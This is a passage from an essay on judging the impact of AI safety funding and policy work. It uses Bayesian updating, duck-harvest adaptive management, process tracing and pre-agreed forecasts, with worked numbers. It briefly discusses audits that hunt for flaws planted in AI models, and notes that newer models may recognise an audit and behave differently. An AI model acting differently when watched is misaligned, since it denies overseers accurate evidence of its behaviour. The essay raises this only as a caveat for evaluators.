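Sweden's budget reform of the 1990s came before the method had a name, but it followed much of its pattern. The deficit passed 10% of national income in 1993. A government-commissioned study had compared Sweden's budget procedures with those of European Community members and ranked only Italy's lower. This gave officials a specific problem to work on: parliament approved spending piece by piece without first limiting the total. They changed the procedures over several years, and from the 1997 budget parliament agreed the total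 before dividing it up. By 1998 the budget was in surplus. The new procedures don't account for all of the improvement, because the government had also cut spending and raised taxes, and the economy had recovered.

The idea of mimicry applies directly to AI safety policies. A funder that counts published frameworks would equally reward a company that had built the filters Karnofsky described and a company where nobody has the authority to delay a release. Asking which decisions the policy changed would distinguish the two.

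Andrews and colleagues give better advice on starting a reform than on judging whether it worked. A team that fails can always say that it chose the wrong problem or needed another attempt, and the method doesn't require anyone to state in advance what would count as failure. Adaptive management handles this better, but it needs models precise enough to make predictions.

### Updating beliefs about a research strategy

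A foundation that funds alignment research faces the same four kinds of uncertainty that the Service lists for ducks.

| Uncertainty | Duck hunting | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings vary | Ponds dry up | A new model makes a research topic urgent or obsolete |
| Control is partial | Rules don't fix how many birds people shoot | Grants don't fix what researchers discover |
| Observation is partial | Surveys have sampling errors | Uptake inside companies is often secret |
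| The workings are disputed | Additive or compensatory deaths | Whether methods that work on today's models will work on stronger ones |

Suppose the foundation is deciding whether to pay for a large programme of audits, in which researchers examine AI models for hidden flaws. Optimistic staff expect auditors to find 60% of deliberately planted flaws, while pessimistic staff expect 30%. The foundation gives each view a weight of 50% and pays for a trial with ten planted flaws, similar to Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective. The auditors find six.

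Each flaw found doubles the odds in favour of the optimists, since 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each flaw missed multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After six found and four missed:

odds = 2⁶ × (0.4/0.7)⁴ = 64 × 0.107 ≈ 6.8 to 1

weight on the optimists' model = 6.8/7.8 ≈ 87%

Whether the trial was worth paying for is a separate question, and a formula that Runge (2023), in *Managing waterfowl harvest under climate change*, applies to ducks helps to answer it:

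value of perfect information = average of the best result under each model − best average result across the models

Suppose a large audit programme is worth 10 points to the foundation if the optimists are right and 2 if the pessimists are, while spending the same money on better tools is worth 5 in either case. If both models are given equal weight, the audits average 6 points, so a passive manager would fund them straight away. Someone who knew which model was right would choose the audits if it was the optimists' and the tools if it was the pessimists', for an average of 7.5 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.5 points.

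A trial with ten planted flaws gives imperfect information. The foundation should fund the audits if the auditors find at least five flaws and the tools otherwise, which raises the expected result from 6 points to about 6.9. An active manager would run the trial first if it cost less than 0.9 points, even though the audits already look better. If the tools had been worth only 1 point, the audits would be the better choice under both models, so the trial would have no value.

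The foundation must also consider that both groups may be wrong. If auditors find 45% of flaws, the evidence favours neither model on average, but chance will still shift weight towards one of them. After 100 planted flaws, there is roughly a 60% chance that one of the two wrong models has a weight above 95%. Including a third model that predicts 45% would solve this particular problem. A more general safeguard is to check whether the results are plausible even under the leading model, as the Service did when none of the models predicted the rise of 1999.

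Problem-driven iteration makes more sense for the many research questions where nobody can yet say what number to predict. The foundation could ask the staff who test models before release what they are struggling with, and fund several attempts of two or three months each on one of their problems. It would stop the attempts that didn't help and bring in testers from other companies as one began to work. Once a method was stable enough to test repeatedly, staff could write down rival predictions about it.

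This approach would suit work on problems that developers already have, but it would be poorly suited to agent foundations, because no tester today needs a theory of ideal reasoning. A portfolio limited to problems that practitioners nominate would leave out dangers they haven't met yet.

### Where ducks and research differ

The Service repeats its decision every year, yet after 24 yearly counts the weights on the two competing views of hunting were still 72% and 28%. MIRI changed its main strategy only three times between 2017 and 2024. A foundation can't learn about such rare choices by repeating them, so it has to break them into smaller questions that researchers can test many times, such as how often auditors find planted flaws. It may then favour research with quick results over more important research. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by themselves, in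 which case even a well-supported weight wouldn't show how well auditors find the flaws that matter.

AI also changes faster than prairie ponds do, and even the ponds change enough to make hunting rules harder to set. Runge points out that forecasts for duck hunting assume the future environment will resemble the past, which climate change makes less likely. In theoretical work that his project presented to the Harvest Management Working Group, managers who overlooked a fall in the number of ducks the land could support allowed too little hunting, while those who overlooked a fall in the growth rate allowed too much. So a foundation can't correct for change just by being more cautious.

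A 60% success rate on this year's models may be a poor guide to next year's, especially if the new ones recognise an audit and behave differently. A crude remedy is to move the weights part of the way back towards equality whenever a new generation of models appears. For example, taking the square root of the odds would reduce them from 6.8 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, and the optimists' weight from 87% to 72%. How far to move the weights is a guess, but keeping the full 87% assumes that nothing relevant has changed.

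The most serious difference is that some mistakes in AI can't be undone. If the Service allows too much hunting, it can tighten the rules the following year, and the population will probably recover. A foundation can't withdraw a published method that turns out to make dangerous systems easier to build, and nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Active adaptive management is especially dangerous here because it can favour a risky action for the information it would provide. A foundation could guard against this by ruling out irreversible actions before comparing the rest, and by running its most informative experiments on small models with flaws it has planted.

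## Whether claims about complex impact can be proved wrong

Officials who set hunting rules lose confidence in a model that predicts badly, but researchers rarely attach predictions to their claims of impact. Critics can therefore raise a serious objection to any method for judging indirect effects, that no outcome could prove its claims wrong. Suppose a paper proposes a rule for AI developers. If a state enacts the rule, the paper's authors count it as a success. If the state votes it down, they say the paper has made the next attempt easier. If nobody mentions the paper, they point out that lawmakers seldom cite their sources. When influence is indirect, delayed, shared and unpredictable, the authors can reconcile any of these outcomes with their claim of impact.

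Probability theory supports the charge. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The probabilities of success, failure and silence add up to 100% whether or not the paper mattered. So if success is more likely when the paper mattered, failure or silence must be less likely, and at least one of them is evidence against the claim that it mattered. Anyone who says neither counts against that claim cannot use the new law as evidence for it.

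Vague wording is a large part of why claims about complex impact are hard to prove wrong. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, gives the example "the programme had benefits", which nobody could refute because even a disastrous programme has probably helped someone. She would replace "organisation X has influenced institution Y's policy" with a claim about which document people at Y used, how they used it, and which section of the policy resulted. The narrower claim is less impressive, but an evaluator could prove it wrong.

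### Complexity, contribution and value

People sometimes defend a claim of influence by showing that the system is complex. These are separate claims, and whether the work was worth its cost is a further one. Different evidence would refute each:

- "The system is complex." This would be wrong if a simple model, written down beforehand, kept predicting what happened. For instance, developers might reliably adopt any safety method that costs them less than a certain amount, no matter who proposes it.
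- "The paper contributed to the law." This would be wrong if the drafters had finished the relevant section before anyone could have read the paper, or if they took it from another source.
- "The paper was worth its cost." This would be wrong if the law did no good, if the paper changed too little of it, or if the same money would have achieved more elsewhere.

Evidence of complexity doesn't show that the paper contributed. If anything, it should make the authors less confident, since a complex system contains more rival causes. Claims about value are harder to test than claims about contribution, because they also require an estimate of how much the paper changed and a judgement about whether the change was good. Two people could agree on every fact about a law that slows AI development and still disagree about whether the law was good.

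### Four tests for a single case

Process tracing is a way to test a claim about what caused a particular result. The evaluator works out what evidence each explanation would have left, then looks for it. According to *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, political scientists have used the method for decades, and it has much in common with contribution analysis because both weigh alternative explanations for the outcome of a single case. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne start with contribution analysis and use process tracing to strengthen the conclusions.

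The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted the evidence into four tests in 1997:

- A hoop test looks for something that would almost certainly be there if the claim were true. If the paper shaped the law, the drafters very probably had a copy. A claim that fails this test is in serious trouble, but many false claims would pass it.
- A smoking gun is something that would hardly ever be there if the claim were false, such as an unusual definition that appears word for word in both the paper and the law. Many papers influence laws without leaving such a trace, so its absence proves little.
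- A doubly decisive test does both jobs. An example would be a complete drafting file that records the source of every clause. Evaluators of policy work rarely get one.
- A straw in the wind is only slightly more likely if the claim is true. One of the authors might have spoken at a conference that a drafter attended.

Befani warns that evaluators tend to look for smoking guns and neglect hoop tests because they hope to confirm the claim. She also gives a rule for evaluators who don't want to use numbers. A claim has strong support if it passes every hoop test and they find at least one smoking gun. The opposite claim has strong support if the original claim fails a hoop test and a search for smoking guns finds nothing. An evaluator who looked only for smoking guns, and found none, can say only that the claim may be false.

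### Putting probabilities on the tests

In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) turned the tests into a method they call contribution tracing and illustrated it with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. In a 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish government committee that studies aid, Befani says the idea grew out of process tracing at Oxfam, and that she and colleagues soon applied it to an evaluation of policy influence. Itad's *Bayesian Confidence Updating* draws lessons from a more recent evaluation for the British government.

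The evaluator estimates three numbers before looking at the evidence. The prior is her confidence in the claim so far. The other two are the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, which also updated the weights on the duck models, then gives her new confidence:

new confidence = (prior × chance if true) / (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

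Suppose she starts with 30% confidence that a paper shaped a law. She thinks distinctive shared wording would turn up 40% of the time if it did and 2% of the time if it didn't. If she finds such wording:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.134 ≈ 90%

If she doesn't find it, she uses the chances of not finding it, which are 60% and 98%:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.866 ≈ 21%

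The table applies the same formula to an example of each test, always starting from 30%.

| Test | Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The drafters had the paper | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | Distinctive shared wording | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | A full drafting file names the paper as a source | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
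| Straw in the wind | An author and a drafter attended the same conference | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |

Finding that the drafters never had the paper would cut the evaluator's confidence in the claim from 30% to about 4%, which is as close to a refutation as is usually possible in policy work. Finding none of the paper's distinctive wording in the law would also count against the claim, but much less. If the drafters had the paper but the law shares no distinctive wording with it, her confidence would be about 33%, close to where it started.

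The arithmetic also shows that anyone who expects to become more confident whatever they find has made a mistake. Before the evaluator compares the texts, she has a 13.4% chance of finding shared wording, which would raise her confidence to 90%, and an 86.6% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 21%. The average of those two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is the 30% she started with.

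A figure of 90% means 90% confidence that the paper contributed, not that it deserves 90% of the credit. Befani and Mayne say their own procedure aims only at "increasing our confidence" that there was an impact, not at measuring it. A paper that supplied one minor definition could score higher than a paper that persuaded the governor to support the bill in private, because the definition left a better trace.

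### Who chooses the numbers?

Doctors can count how often a test comes back positive in patients with and without a disease. Nobody has such records for papers and laws, so the 40% and the 2% are somebody's judgement. Befani describes established ways to collect such judgements from experts, some of which let the experts discuss their answers while others combine answers given separately. She also allows ranges instead of single figures. In her example of matching text, the evaluator starts with 50% confidence in the claim and puts the chance of finding the text at 50% if the claim is true and 5–15% if it is false. Finding the text then raises the confidence to 77–91%.

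The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of a match without influence. Such a match would be quite likely if the authors and the drafters had both borrowed the wording from a company's safety policy. Raising the estimate from 2% to 20% lowers the evaluator's confidence from 90% to 46%. The prior also matters. With the estimate at 2%, a prior of 10% gives a confidence of 69%, and a prior of 50% gives 95%.

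Befani explains why evaluators might underestimate the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is false. They may forget a rival paper, look harder for links to the organisation they are evaluating, or take at face value the praise of an official who is on good terms with it. She thinks they may also underestimate the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, because a failed hoop test then counts less against the claim. So when an evaluator or client wants a claim to be true, she trusts high estimates of both chances more than low ones.

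BetterEvaluation describes the approach as transparent and replicable. It is transparent because a reader who doubts the 2% can substitute another figure and see what changes. It is replicable only in that the same numbers always give the same answer, and two evaluators might well choose different numbers. To make the 2% less arbitrary, an evaluator could compare the law with many similar papers that the drafters couldn't have seen, and count how many share equally distinctive wording with it.

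Another difficulty is that pieces of evidence may not be independent. Befani calculates that six independent straws in the wind, each 60% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if it is false, would raise confidence from 50% to 92%. Ten would raise it above 98%. This helps in evaluating alignment research, which leaves many weak traces and few strong ones. But if six officials had agreed beforehand what to tell the evaluator, their interviews would count as only one straw and raise confidence to 60%.

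In Befani's main example, three pieces of evidence together raise confidence from 50% to almost 99%: broad similarity between two documents, matching text, and an exchange of confidential drafts. She treats the three as independent for illustration, but acknowledges that an exchange of drafts makes similar content more likely, so the true figure is probably lower. Policy people in AI safety tend to know one another and read the same papers, so an evaluator in this field should be cautious about counting their testimonials as independent evidence.

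### Forecasts agreed before the money moves

Evaluators usually trace a process after they know how it ended, which makes it easy to choose tests that the claim will pass. In 2026 Jack Lewars, the founder of Ultra Philanthropy, which advises large donors, proposed that AI governance groups and their donors agree in writing on a handful of outcomes before the donor sends any money. The group would put a probability on each outcome. The two sides would score all the outcomes once a year, including the failures.

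Lewars thinks donors currently learn very little. One grantee reported making 20 policy recommendations as a success, and admitted only when pressed that governments had at least partly implemented just a fifth of them. He also cites a finding by Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that has received a $301,600 grant from Founders Pledge. Of 22 major donors who earn to give (choose a career partly to have more to give away), 13 couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at frontier AI companies. The group is small, and the finding concerns what donors know, so it is not evidence that the work fails. Future Matters attributes the donors' uncertainty to the difficulty of judging the work from outside, while Lewars blames donors for not asking the right questions in time.

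His worked example is a plan that his firm agreed with a climate advocacy group in 2025. The group gave itself a 60% chance of protecting a tax credit for geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 25% chance of protecting a loan subsidy at the Department of Energy. It also estimated a 65% chance that a bipartisan bill on building permits would pass in the current Congress. The group could easily have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers instead, but that would have measured only its activity.

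Lewars argues that because fundraisers often list impressive milestones, it helps to ask their colleagues who run the programme how likely each one is, as a percentage. The percentages can also reveal that a group may be choosing easy targets, for example if it gives itself a 95% chance of everything. He wants donors to judge whether the forecasts were accurate, and to accept that an ambitious group will often miss its targets.

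Accuracy takes a long time to judge, however. Suppose a group lists eight unlikely outcomes for the year, gives each a one-in-eight chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, this would still happen (7/8)⁸ ≈ 34% of the time, so a donor should give little weight to one such year. Three such years in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. In practice, a single election can decide several outcomes, which makes a run of failures more likely and therefore weaker evidence against the forecasts.

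A more serious limitation is that the climate group mostly forecast events rather than its own effect on them. If the permits bill passes, the 65% forecast will look sensible even if the group did nothing. A donor could also ask the group or outside forecasters how likely the bill would be to pass without the group's work. If the group said 60%, it would be claiming to raise the chance by five percentage points, and the donor could decide whether that was worth the grant.

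Even a good pair of forecasts doesn't establish what the group itself contributed. Process tracing can help if the group also writes down in advance the traces it expects to leave. It might name the staff it expects to ask for its advice, and it might deposit a copy of the definitions it hopes to see in the bill. When the bill appears, an evaluator would check these predictions, and the group couldn't go looking for resemblances afterwards.

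Lewars estimated that a plan should take a group about half a day. Someone who had done this work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for a single funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own measures. The commenter suggested that major donors agree on a shared vocabulary. Lewars supported using the same measures and said funders should negotiate them with one another, since a grantee has less power to insist. He also said that reporting on a plan like the climate group's would take under ten minutes, although he conceded that most grantees want to add explanations. Both may be right, because choosing outcomes takes much longer than scoring them.

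Making forecasts public is a harder problem than the paperwork involved. Future Matters points out that a group can ruin its relationships with policymakers by publicly claiming credit for their policy. A public forecast that a named senator will adopt the group's text could do the same damage before the senator has decided. The donor could keep such forecasts private and show them to an independent evaluator, but the group might then publish only the ones that came true.

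### When nobody can observe the final result

Ryan Kidd of MATS raised the hardest case in his 2026 exchange about training programmes. He thought that most of the value of AI safety work comes from reducing existential risk, which is "unobservable directly in the near-term", and that near-term proxies for it may be highly misleading. He gave the example of RLHF, whose widespread use doesn't settle the dispute over it.

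A calculation shows how little a quiet decade would prove. Suppose a research programme either halves the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, or has no effect, and an evaluator considers the two equally likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95.1% if the programme works and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% if it doesn't. After ten quiet years, her confidence that it works should be

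0.951 / (0.951 + 0.904) ≈ 51%

At that rate it would take more than 580 quiet years to reach 95%. A catastrophe would lower her confidence only to about 34%.

Proxies do mislead people. Commenters on Lewars's proposal suggested counting the staff a group had placed in government, and he replied that a placement means little unless the person can affect decisions. He recalled an organisation that was proud of a former participant who had written a memo on AI safety for the US National Security Council. A week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

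Some commenters thought Kidd was claiming too much of an exemption. One told him that anyone who doesn't know what a good outcome is probably has no reason to do the work at all. Kidd accepted the point, but added that someone who expects disaster by default might still want to fund many speculative projects, because they have more to gain than to lose. That can be a reasonable way to bet, but it doesn't show that any of the projects worked. The bet is also reasonable only if the projects are unlikely to make things worse, which the dispute over RLHF puts in doubt.

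Kidd and Lewars disagree less than they seem to. Lewars accepts that no monitoring plan will settle whether slowing down AI is good, and Kidd says he would like an independent evaluator for AI safety. They differ on how much the intermediate results are worth. The table separates claims that an evaluator can test soon from those that can only be tested later.

| Claim | Testable in the near term? | What would count against it |
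|---|---|---|
| A developer uses a method because of this research | Yes, with access to staff | The engineers had chosen it before they knew of the research |
| A law contains a rule because of this paper | Yes | The drafters never had the paper, or took the rule from elsewhere |
| A programme brought people into safety jobs sooner | Yes, with a near-miss comparison | Applicants just rejected find such jobs equally fast |
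| A method makes today's models safer | Mostly | Models without it do as well on tests they can't recognise as tests |
| It will work on much stronger models | Partly | It works less well on each new generation |
| The research lowered the risk of extinction | No | Only the failure of an earlier step |
| The research was worth its cost | Only under stated assumptions about the value of lower risk | An earlier step fails, or cheaper work achieves the same |

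An evaluator can therefore refute some claims about extinction risk without being able to confirm any. If the researchers say their method will lower the risk because developers will use it, and no developer does, they were wrong about that route. They could still say that it helped in some other way, perhaps by inspiring students. Adding routes afterwards like this lets the same story fit success, failure and silence. An evaluator can prevent this by having the researchers name their routes at the start. Any route they add later needs its own evidence and a new prediction.

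Passing the early tests should raise confidence only to a limited extent. If a route has four steps and an evaluator is 80% sure of each, given that the ones before it hold, she should be about 41% sure of the whole route. For alignment research, the last step is usually the least certain because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by stating what they expect to see in each new generation of models if their claims are right.
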